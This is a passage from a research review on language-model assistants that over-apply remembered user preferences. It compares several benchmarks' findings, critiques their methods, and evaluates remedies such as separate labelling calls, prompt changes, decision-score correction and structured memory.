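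Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones, as though models differed only in how strongly they apply preferences overall. Their figures only partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all applied between 87% and 89% of the suitable preferences, but the share of unsuitable ones they applied ranged from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro.

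The mistakes also harmed some models' messages more than others'. Another model rated how well each message achieved its purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 4.9 to 3.7 when preferences were in its memory, while GPT-5.2's stayed above 4.9. All the models had trouble leaving out emojis and nicknames. GPT-5.2 was much better at leaving out an unsuitable role or format.

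These preferences may not cover letters to other people. A typical one says that the user prefers "responses" in the format of a school newsletter. Most people would take "responses" to mean the assistant's replies to her, not a petition to the immigration service. The models' mistake may therefore be that they apply the statement too widely. The noodle restaurant case is different because the user's preference clearly covers the meal but conflicts with what her companion can eat.

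### Preferences with little bearing on the request

Many requests have nothing to do with anything the assistant remembers. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models notice this. Their benchmark, RPEval, gives each combination of a preference and a request one of three labels:

- "Ignore" means that the preference would not improve the answer and might spoil it.
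- "Support" means that using the preference would help, but a general answer would also be fine. A liking for spicy food has this status when someone asks for a restaurant.
- "Dominate" means that the answer has to respect the preference, as when a vegetarian asks what to eat.

By these labels, PrefEval consists entirely of "dominate" cases.

In one "ignore" case, a user who enjoyed challenging routes asked for a family-friendly drive with children. GPT-4.1 recommended three kilometres of gravel road, a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream.

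To build RPEval, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write everyday requests and then invent preferences to fit each label. This produced 8,255 combinations, and human annotators checked a test set of 953. People and models then had to pick the right label for one preference at a time.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
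| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

"Ignore" was the hardest label for people too, but the models were far worse at it. The gap grew when a request came with several preferences. People labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and the models did so in 2% to 6%.

As in PairPref, choosing a label and writing an answer were quite different tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, almost never chose "ignore", but when writing answers it correctly ignored the preference in 38% of cases. The other three models did so in only 2% to 8%. A developer who tested assistants only with multiple-choice questions could therefore pick the wrong model.

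Feng and colleagues also tried cases in which a large commercial assistant had failed real users. With an ordinary prompt, a model handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with about 1% of RPEval's. Its errors had an average severity of 1.9 out of 5 on the commercial cases and 3.5 on RPEval's. RPEval therefore seems to be much harder than the commercial cases, although Feng and colleagues say that the two sets show highly consistent patterns, and the kinds of error may well be the same. The comparison also can't show how often the commercial assistant fails, because developers had chosen these cases because they were failures.

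Some requests have so little to do with the user's memories that any personal reference in the answer would be strange. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests, for example a question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS from a user who mostly talks about cooking. It scores answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for avoiding unnecessary personalization. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 on these questions without memory, and between 25.7 and 69.0 with memory, depending on which of four memory systems was attached.

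The first figure is unsurprising, because a model without memories has none to bring up. The fall is still striking for questions about web protocols. OP-Bench's main result, that memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, is harder to interpret, because only a quarter of its 1,700 questions test whether a model brings up irrelevant memories. Just over half test whether it gives similar answers to different questions about one of the user's interests, and the rest test whether it flatters the user or accepts false claims. Users should expect some similarity from personalization. If a user likes cheap hotels and asks about three cities, all three answers should probably mention cheap hotels.

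*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models with and without personal information about the user. Its benchmark, PRISK, gives a model the user's profile, some of her earlier conversations, both, or neither. Preferences are one of ten attributes in the profile, which also include age, job, health and mood, so the results are only partly about preferences.

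When the models knew nothing about the user, they scored nearly 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal references on questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. When they had both the user's profile and conversations, the average fell by 45.9 points, with scores ranging from 96.5 for GPT-5.4-mini to 15.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test with three of the models, adding a profile also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

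PRISK also measured what personalized advice leaves out. For each of 100 open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues pooled the models' suggestions, about twenty per question, and worked out which would be useful to each of 50 invented people. The models' answers included on average 81% of a person's useful suggestions when the models had no personal information, and 40% when they had both the profile and the earlier conversations. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a shorter, more focused list can be better. But users have no way of seeing a good suggestion that the assistant left out because of their age or income, though they can see the mistake when it makes an irrelevant remark about their love of cooking.

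### Preferences that belong to one context

In the tests so far, the model receives a preference and has to decide whether to use it. A real assistant often has to learn the preference first, including where it applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants help revising a paper. When she works with Dr. Chen, she wants to focus on classical methods because they have disagreed about this before. When she works with Dr. Park, who favours computational methods, she wants to embrace those. An assistant that stored "prefers classical methods" after one conversation would give her the wrong draft for Dr. Park.

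CUPID contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The user says whom or what the task involves but only hints at her preference, by criticizing the assistant's drafts until it gets them right. The model has to infer which preference applies to the new request. In a third of the histories, the user has the opposite preference in some other context, and in another third she has changed her mind.

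GPT-4o compared each inferred preference with the real one, point by point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, but only 49% of what it inferred was correct, and it captured 65% of what the user wanted. When it saw only the relevant conversations, those figures rose to 70% and 85%, so finding the right context was a large part of the problem.

The same was true when the models wrote answers. Their average scores for matching the user's preference ranged from 4.8 to 7.7 out of 10. When Kim and colleagues told them the preference, the range rose to between 7.4 and 9.7, so the models could do what the user wanted once they knew what it was.

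Kim and colleagues also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences. In 86% of them, the model had taken a preference from the wrong context, for example by giving Dr. Park's paper the treatment the user wanted for Dr. Chen's. Yet most models scored only a few points lower when the history contained an opposite preference. The models seem to have had trouble connecting preferences to contexts whether or not two preferences conflicted. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

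### How far to trust the figures

These percentages don't measure how often people meet such mistakes in daily use. The researchers filled their benchmarks with cases that call for setting a preference aside, which make up half of the situations in PairPref and about two thirds of the judgments in BenchPreS. Suppose that only one in fifty real requests involving a remembered preference calls for an exception, and that an assistant wrongly applies the preference in 80% of those exceptions. It would then make this mistake in 1.6% of all requests involving a remembered preference. Even that rate might be serious if one of the mistakes affected something important, such as a flight to a funeral.

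The users in these tests are also mostly invented. OP-Bench draws on long dialogues between two people, one of whom Hu and colleagues treat as the assistant. PRISK takes some of its profiles from Reddit posts, but its earlier conversations are synthetic. An assistant's memories of real users are probably patchier, and real users can object when the assistant gets something wrong.

Language models did most of the grading, and the human checks on them vary in quality. For BenchPreS, the judge model agreed with a person on 88.7% of 300 decisions about whether a message had used a preference. For PRISK, six people reviewed the judge's work and agreed with it 84% to 90% of the time. But on two of the three measures they saw its scores and reasons first, which may have made agreement more likely. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on PairPref's written answers.

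Indirect evidence suggests that PairPref's judge wasn't just finding reliance on preferences in every answer. Lu and colleagues also had six models answer the requests without any memories. When the preference should not have guided the answer, the judge gave these answers an average score of 8 to 16 out of 100 for relying on it, compared with 65 to 84 for answers written with the memories. Chance resemblance between the answers and the preferences can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

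A stronger objection is that PairPref is too strict about written answers, because in the second situation it counts any reliance on the preference, even implicit, as a failure. But an outweighed preference should often still influence the answer. The best booking for the funeral is the cheapest flight that arrives on time, and a judge might well fail this answer for relying on the user's preference for low prices. PairPref is more lenient when models choose between replies. In the noodle example, one acceptable reply for the shared bowl is a medium-heat hot pot with the chili oil on the side, which partly suits the user's taste.

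But this can't account for most of the failures. The judge gave an answer 50 points for relying on the preference implicitly and 100 for relying on it explicitly, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 67.4 in the second situation. It must have scored zero in at least the 18% of pairs that it got right, so more than half of its answers must have relied on the preference explicitly.

Lu and colleagues also excluded pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities without choosing, as in "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company." This rule and a check for invalid output removed 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model. The user had already described her circumstances, so a hedged answer left her to work out the choice herself. Some hedging is sensible when an assistant doesn't know the circumstances. Even if every excluded pair counted as a success, the models would have succeeded in only about 9%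 to 29% of pairs, instead of 4% to 18%.

PairPref's correct answers are open to some doubt. Two people checked 200 of its pairs and agreed with the original labels in 180. Lu and colleagues had already rewritten situations in 107 of the 200, and all 20 disagreements were among these, though they may have left the other 93 alone because those were the clearest. In 35 of the 200 pairs, at least one of the two people did not reject the reply that followed the preference in the situation where following it was supposed to be wrong. Some of the models' apparent mistakes in choosing replies may therefore be matters of taste.

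BenchPreS avoids such disputes by leaving out unclear cases. Three of its own researchers labelled the preferences and kept only those they all agreed on, which removed 5.7%. They had already dropped some tasks, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner, because what is suitable there depends so much on the relationship. RPEval's procedure was more questionable. When an annotator disagreed with GPT-4.1's proposed label, the researchers showed the annotator the model's reasons. They kept the item only if everyone who had disagreed then accepted the label, so every label in the test set is one that GPT-4.1 proposed.

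Clear cases make the errors easy to interpret, since hardly anyone wants jokes in a message to a loan officer. But they reveal little about the decisions an assistant would find hardest, such as whether to joke in a message to a former partner. The assistant might do best to ask the user in those cases, but BenchPreS doesn't allow it to, because the prompt tells the model to write only the message itself.

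Some of the prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour they were meant to measure. The BenchPreS prompt says that memories "should be considered". PRISK puts the profile at the end of the user's own message, and a person who mentions her job and her health in a question usually wants the answer to take them into account. PairPref's prompt is fairer, because it tells models to use memories when relevant and not to force them into the answer, but the models still over-applied them.

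### Preferences worded as rules

PairPref's failures may partly reflect the wording of its preferences. The coffee drinker "only drinks" hand-poured single-origin coffee and "rules out" the alternatives, which is closer to "never book a layover" than to "I prefer cheaper options". Someone who really drinks nothing else might rather go without coffee than use the urn, in which case "Skip the urn" was good advice. The label is correct only if she would accept worse coffee when she has little credit, and she never said she would. The woman who finds milder food not worth ordering also leaves little room for exceptions, although her companion's hiccups are a good reason to make one.

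Strict wording can't fully explain why models over-apply preferences, because they over-apply milder statements too. The preferences in BenchPreS mostly say that a user "prefers" something, and GPT-5.2 still applied 41% of the unsuitable ones. Comparing that figure with PairPref's wouldn't show how much the wording matters, because the two benchmarks use different models, tasks, prompts and judges.

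RPEval varies the strength of the wording, but not independently of the situation. Its instructions told GPT-4.1 to write weak preferences in a casual, plain style and strong ones with more detail and emotion. A preference that should dominate the answer is therefore likely to sound more forceful than one the assistant should ignore. This is realistic, since people speak more forcefully about things that matter to them, but it means a model could pick some of the right labels from the tone alone.

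PrefEval and RPEval also vary whether the user states a preference directly or hints at it in conversation, but not whether she says "usually" or "always". None of the seven benchmarks discussed here appears to test the same situation with both a plain general statement and versions that contain such words.

A researcher could easily build the missing test from PairPref by keeping the market hall, the wristband and the request, and changing only the model's memory of the user: she prefers hand-poured coffee, she usually drinks it, or she never drinks anything else. A model that distinguished between them would recommend the urn most readily after "usually" and least readily after "never". If the wording made a large difference, some of PairPref's failures would look more like following strict rules than poor judgment.

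If the wording made no difference, the models would be treating a mild preference and a strict rule alike. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's experiments give some reason to expect this, because the models they tested drew much the same conclusions from "dogs have tails" as from "all dogs have tails". But those models were older, and the questions were about logic. A user who wrote "usually" would have good reason to be annoyed if her assistant ignored the word.

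## Why models over-apply preferences and what reduces it

A model that puts jokes in a loan application may not recognize that they are out of place, or it may recognize this and include them anyway. Teaching it more about loan applications would help only in the first case. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tried to find out which happens.

One study divides handling a preference into three stages: knowing whether it applies, deciding whether to use it, and writing an answer that follows that decision. The study tested four open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on BenchPreS and on the two versions of RPEval, one with stated preferences and the other with hinted ones.

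### What models know about unsuitable preferences

Jang and colleagues first asked the models only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. But when it wrote the messages, a judge model gave it 9.44 out of 10 for leakage, meaning it used those same preferences almost without restraint. It scored only 8.23 for using the suitable ones.

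The two prompts in this comparison weren't equivalent. The labelling prompt gave conflict with the context's norms as a reason to suppress a preference. The writing prompt included an instruction to use the stored information and consider what was relevant, but didn't mention norms. Models have also judged preferences much less accurately in other tests. Feng and colleagues found that models correctly chose "ignore" in at most 38% of cases, though those models were older and had three labels to choose from.

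A model might also lose track of which preferences are unsuitable once it has to write. Jang and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, in this case whether the preference the model has just read is suitable. If such a simple calculation predicts this accurately on new examples, the numbers must contain the information.

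Researchers trained probes on models that were labelling preferences, then tested the probes on the same models as they prepared to write. In the middle and later layers, the probes generally scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. The models therefore seem to retain the information the probes detected when they have to write.

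However, a probe can't show that a model uses this information, and the probe itself may rely on shortcuts. It could do well on BenchPreS partly by learning that humour seldom suits a formal letter, and on RPEval partly by detecting which preferences are forcefully worded. Jang and colleagues also found that a probe's confidence about a preference didn't reliably predict whether the model would handle it correctly.

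### How the prospect of answering changes the decision

Jang and colleagues next asked the models to label every preference and then write the answer in the same response. A model can fail by ignoring a correct label or by following a wrong one. Following a wrong label was more common in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The models often labelled preferences less accurately than when judging was their only task. On BenchPreS, Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled 19% of unsuitable preferences, down from 84%, and 100% of suitable ones, up from 87%, because it now rarely chose "Suppress". Gemma got worse on both kinds, falling from 99% to 90% on unsuitable preferences and from 88% to 64% on suitable ones. A lean towards "Apply" wouldn't explain the drop on suitable preferences.

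To study the change more closely, Jang and colleagues calculated a decision score from the probabilities that a model gives the two labels just before it chooses one:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score favours "Apply" and a negative one favours "Suppress". For example, probabilities of 80% and 20% give a score of about 1.4.

Suppose a model's scores average +3 for suitable preferences and −2 for unsuitable ones. If the two averages move closer together, the model is probably getting worse at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. If both averages rise by 3, it can tell them apart just as well, but it will label many unsuitable preferences "Apply".

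Jang and colleagues compared three versions of the labelling prompt. The first asked only for labels, the second added that the model would then have to write "Task completed.", and the third added that it would then have to write a personalized answer. They read the scores before the models wrote anything further, so only the announcement of the next task could affect the scores. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences, so that one mistake couldn't cause the next. The table shows how the scores on BenchPreS changed from the labels-only version.

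| Model | Shift when an answer must follow | Shift when "Task completed." must follow | Change in discrimination when an answer must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | +3.03 | +0.11 | −0.048 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +2.44 | +0.19 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.26 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +5.17 | −0.47 | −0.037 |

Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one, hardly changed, while the scores rose a great deal. Ministral-3-14B's average shift would raise a 12% chance of the label "Apply" to 61%. On RPEval the shifts were smaller, between 0.30 and 1.45.

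The models may still have become slightly worse at discriminating. Their discrimination fell in nine of the 12 combinations, by at most 0.068, and some of the noise margins were wide enough to hide a real loss. Prompt wording also matters. A simpler instruction without the words "Apply" and "Suppress" reduced Ministral-3-14B's average shift from 1.51 to 0.89. Replacing the answer with an arithmetic task produced a shift of 0.47, so some of the effect may come from having any real work to do next.

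If the main problem is a shift, subtracting it should help. Jang and colleagues estimated each model's average shift on a fifth of the data, then subtracted that constant from the model's scores before it chose its labels. Ministral-3-8B then labelled 71% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences correctly, up from 15%, and Gemma labelled 95% correctly, up from 86%. The correction sometimes had a much smaller effect on written answers. On the version of RPEval that states preferences, leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 10 for three models and not at all for Gemma. The models wrongly suppressed up to five percentage points more of the suitable preferences, but their answers followed suitable preferences as well as before.

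Subtracting a constant makes the model require stronger evidence before it applies a preference, and a developer could subtract more for purchases that are hard to undo. In the earlier example, where wrongly applying a preference was five times as bad as wrongly setting it aside, the five-sixths threshold corresponds to a decision score of about 1.6. This adjustment would work only if the model's probabilities matched how often preferences apply, which these experiments didn't test.

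A simpler remedy is to get the labels in a separate call to the model and put them in the prompt for the answer. The table shows leakage scores on BenchPreS and, in brackets, scores for following suitable preferences.

| Model | Answer only | Labels and answer together | Labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 (7.05) | 8.62 (7.44) | 2.71 (8.31) |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 (7.16) | 6.87 (8.21) | 3.32 (8.39) |
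| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 (7.85) | 3.12 (8.01) | 1.84 (8.75) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 (8.23) | 1.83 (6.81) | 1.06 (8.22) |

Gemma's leakage fell almost to the lowest possible score of 1, and the model followed suitable preferences as well as before. The main drawback is that each request needs an extra call. The method helped much less when models had to infer preferences from past conversations, where leakage stayed between 4.9 and 6.2.

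It might also help less with exceptions like those in PairPref. Lu and colleagues used a separate classifier to decide whether the preference applied in each situation. It judged the preference applicable in 87.9% of the situations where it fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't. Even a model that followed these decisions perfectly would over-apply the preference in about a quarter of the exceptions and miss it in about an eighth of the ordinary cases. That would be far better than models' current answers, but Lu and colleagues have only proposed this two-step test, not run it.

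### Where the lean towards applying comes from

These experiments show where the mistake occurs, but not why models tend to apply preferences. Yoon and colleagues suggest that developers train models to follow users' preferences but give them little training in when to withhold one. Models might then use whatever the user likes out of habit when they are about to write an answer. Yoon and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so this is a guess, but it fits the finding by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues that a few dozen human explanations made models more flexible about spending limits.

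Feng and colleagues attribute over-application to "attraction bias", a model's tendency to reuse words and ideas already in its input. In their example, a user who likes lively gatherings at home asks for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the memory of the user's preference, but became much more likely with it.

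This is one hand-picked case, and almost any explanation of over-application would predict that the memory changes the words. Attraction while writing also can't explain why the decision score shifts before the model starts the answer, though it might explain why irrelevant details appear in an answer after the model has made a sensible decision.

Another possibility is that models treat preferences as instructions, so better instruction-following makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning improved both models' scores on a separate test of instruction-following, but it also made them apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. In one failure, the model treated a newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as a list of requirements and checked off each one.

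In a successful case, a model writing to the US immigration service checked whether each of several similar preferences was appropriate and rejected them. When Yoon and colleagues told Qwen3 to suppress unsuitable preferences, the reasoning version did better than the ordinary version on both measures. Reasoning seems to help a model do the task as it interprets it, whether that means satisfying every preference or choosing among them.

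More reasoning does little on its own to stop models from over-applying preferences. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's leakage score on BenchPreS was 8.04 with a low reasoning budget and 8.06 with a high one. Telling models to decide whether each preference applies as they reason helped more. With reasoning on, this instruction lowered Gemma's leakage score from 9.57 to 5.08, although Gemma also followed suitable preferences slightly less well.

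Claude Opus 5's advice to walk three kilometres for better coffee fits this pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest that once a model has adopted the preference as its goal, it may use further reasoning to find ways around the situation.

### Telling models to be selective

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Yoon and colleagues told models to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to "suppress any preferences that would violate the norms or expectations of the task".

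| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before and after | Suitable preferences applied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

This is a very good tradeoff, especially for Gemini, which applied 74 fewer of every 100 unsuitable preferences and only about four fewer of every 100 suitable ones. The result also suggests that Gemini could already identify most of the unsuitable preferences.

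Lu and colleagues had less success with a prompt explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable. The prompt worked fairly well when models chose between replies. With it, Opus 5 wrongly chose the reply that followed the preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%. But it also chose that reply less often when doing so was right, in 67.6% of cases, down from 76.4%. Seven of the eight models followed applicable preferences less often with the prompt.

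The prompt had less effect on written answers, which Lu and colleagues tested with five models. GPT-6 Astra improved the most. The share of pairs in which it used the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%, and the share in which both answers were suitable rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved slightly, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

The two studies tested different models, but their designs may also help explain the difference. BenchPreS's ordinary prompt encourages models to use memories, so the added sentences partly counteract that encouragement. PairPref's prompt already warns against forcing memories in, so a stricter version has less to correct.

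The exceptions in BenchPreS and PairPref also differ. BenchPreS's exceptions all concern style in formal messages, and the added prompt mentions norms, which are what the model needs to think about. A model could remove most of the mistakes with one rule, such as "no jokes or emojis in official letters". No single rule covers PairPref's exceptions, where the model has to work out from a companion's hiccups that a dish should be mild, or from the credit on a wristband that only the urn is affordable.

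Setting a preference aside is also easier in BenchPreS. A model can leave emojis out of a loan application without replacing them, but a model that stops recommending pour-over coffee has to find something suitable to recommend instead. Giving the same models both sets of tasks with matching prompts could test these explanations. Until then, the 12.8% figure is good evidence about how models handle style preferences in formal writing, such as jokes in letters, but weak evidence about how they handle preferences when making recommendations, such as flights to a funeral.

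### Inferring what the user wants from how she asks

Feng and colleagues propose a method called RP-Reasoner, which treats the wording of a request as a clue to whether a preference applies. Its formula is

P(intent | memory, query) ∝ P(query | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

The intent is what the user wants the assistant to do with the preference. The last term is how likely a user with this preference is to have each intent, and the term before it is how likely she would be to word her request this way if she had that intent. As in Tessler and Goodman's model, the listener reasons backwards from what the speaker chose to say.

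Suppose a user who prefers cheaper options asks, "Which flight gets me to the funeral by noon?" If she wanted price to decide, she would probably have asked for the cheapest flight. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| What she wants | Probability given the memory | Probability of this wording | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore price | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 27% |
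| Consider price | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Let price decide | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 13% |

The assistant should therefore consider price, for example by choosing the cheapest flight that arrives by noon, although before she asked, she most likely wanted it to choose by price.

RP-Reasoner has a language model rank the intents on each of the two terms instead of calculating these probabilities. It then adds the ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total. In the example, the intent to consider price ranks second on the memory and first on the wording, for a total of 3, which is the lowest.

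Ranks discard the size of the differences between probabilities, which can change the result. Suppose she writes "Get me there by noon, whatever it costs", and the probabilities of that wording are 0.5 if she wants to ignore price, 0.1 if she wants to consider it and 0.01 if she wants price to decide the choice. The formula gives a 74% chance that she wants to ignore price. But the two rankings are opposites, so every intent has a total of 4 and RP-Reasoner would choose one at random. In practice, the model is also given the request when it ranks the intents on the memory, which makes such ties less likely but counts the evidence from the request twice.

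The method worked well when a request came with one preference. GPT-4.1 correctly ignored unsuitable preferences in 70% of its answers, up from 6%, and still handled nearly all the suitable ones correctly. Qwen2.5-7B ignored unsuitable preferences in 78% of cases, up from 46%, but its success with suitable ones fell from 94% to 78%.

The results with several preferences were weaker than the averages suggest. When none of the preferences applied, GPT-4.1 handled all of them correctly in 63% of cases, up from zero. When one to three applied and the rest didn't, its success rate stayed at 1%, and none of the four models got above 4%. An assistant with a long list of memories will often face this mix.

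Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant. It handled every preference correctly in 73% of those cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt and 13% for a prompt that only reminded the model to judge whether preferences were relevant. Developers should therefore test even sensible-sounding instructions before using them. RP-Reasoner takes about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

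### Organizing the memories

Developers can also change how a model receives its memories. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues sorted the usual flat list of memories under headings such as "Health", "Finance" and "Employment" without changing the memories themselves. In another version, the model doing the sorting could add up to two headings of its own.

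PersistBench is a benchmark that measures how often memories from one part of a user's life wrongly influence a model's answers about another, and how often models fail to use memories that would help. The table gives averages for the seven models tested.

| Method | Memories wrongly used | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
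| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Flat list with a restrictive prompt | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible headings with a restrictive prompt | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Flexible headings are the only change in the table that reduced both kinds of mistake compared with the flat list. Their effect is modest, but sorting takes little work because a developer does it once and then files each new memory as it arrives. The wrong-use percentages are probably higher than a user would see in single answers, since PersistBench counts a failure if any of three answers to the same request is bad enough.

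The restrictive prompt, which told models to ignore memories unless the task clearly needed them, halved wrong use on average but made some models far too cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of wrong use fell from 64% to 4%, while its rate of missing useful memories rose from zero to 47%. A user might well prefer an assistant that occasionally makes an odd remark to one that misses nearly half of the useful memories.

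Giving the model only the memories most similar to the request produced the worst trade-off. Similarity is also a poor guide to exceptions, because a preference for cheap flights is very similar to a request for a flight to a funeral. When Lu and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each preference was relevant, it labeled the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

Headings have the same limitation. They may keep a note about the user's health out of a letter to her landlord, but her preference for cheap flights would be under the same heading whether she was flying to a funeral or a beach. With the fixed headings, most preferences would go under "Personal", which covers hobbies, lifestyle and tastes of every kind.

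An assistant could instead store each preference with its reason and the situation in which the user stated it. Hannoon and colleagues left the text of every memory unchanged, so their results don't show how much this would help. CUPID offers some indirect support, because its models inferred preferences much better when given only the conversations from the right context.

PairPref's coffee drinker would make a good test if her memory were written in two versions. In one, she drinks only hand-poured coffee because instant coffee makes her ill. In the other, she mentioned drinking only hand-poured coffee while choosing a café for a weekend treat. In the second version she would probably want the coffee from the urn, but in the first, "Skip the urn" could be good advice, and scoring that credits only answers recommending the urn would mark it wrong.
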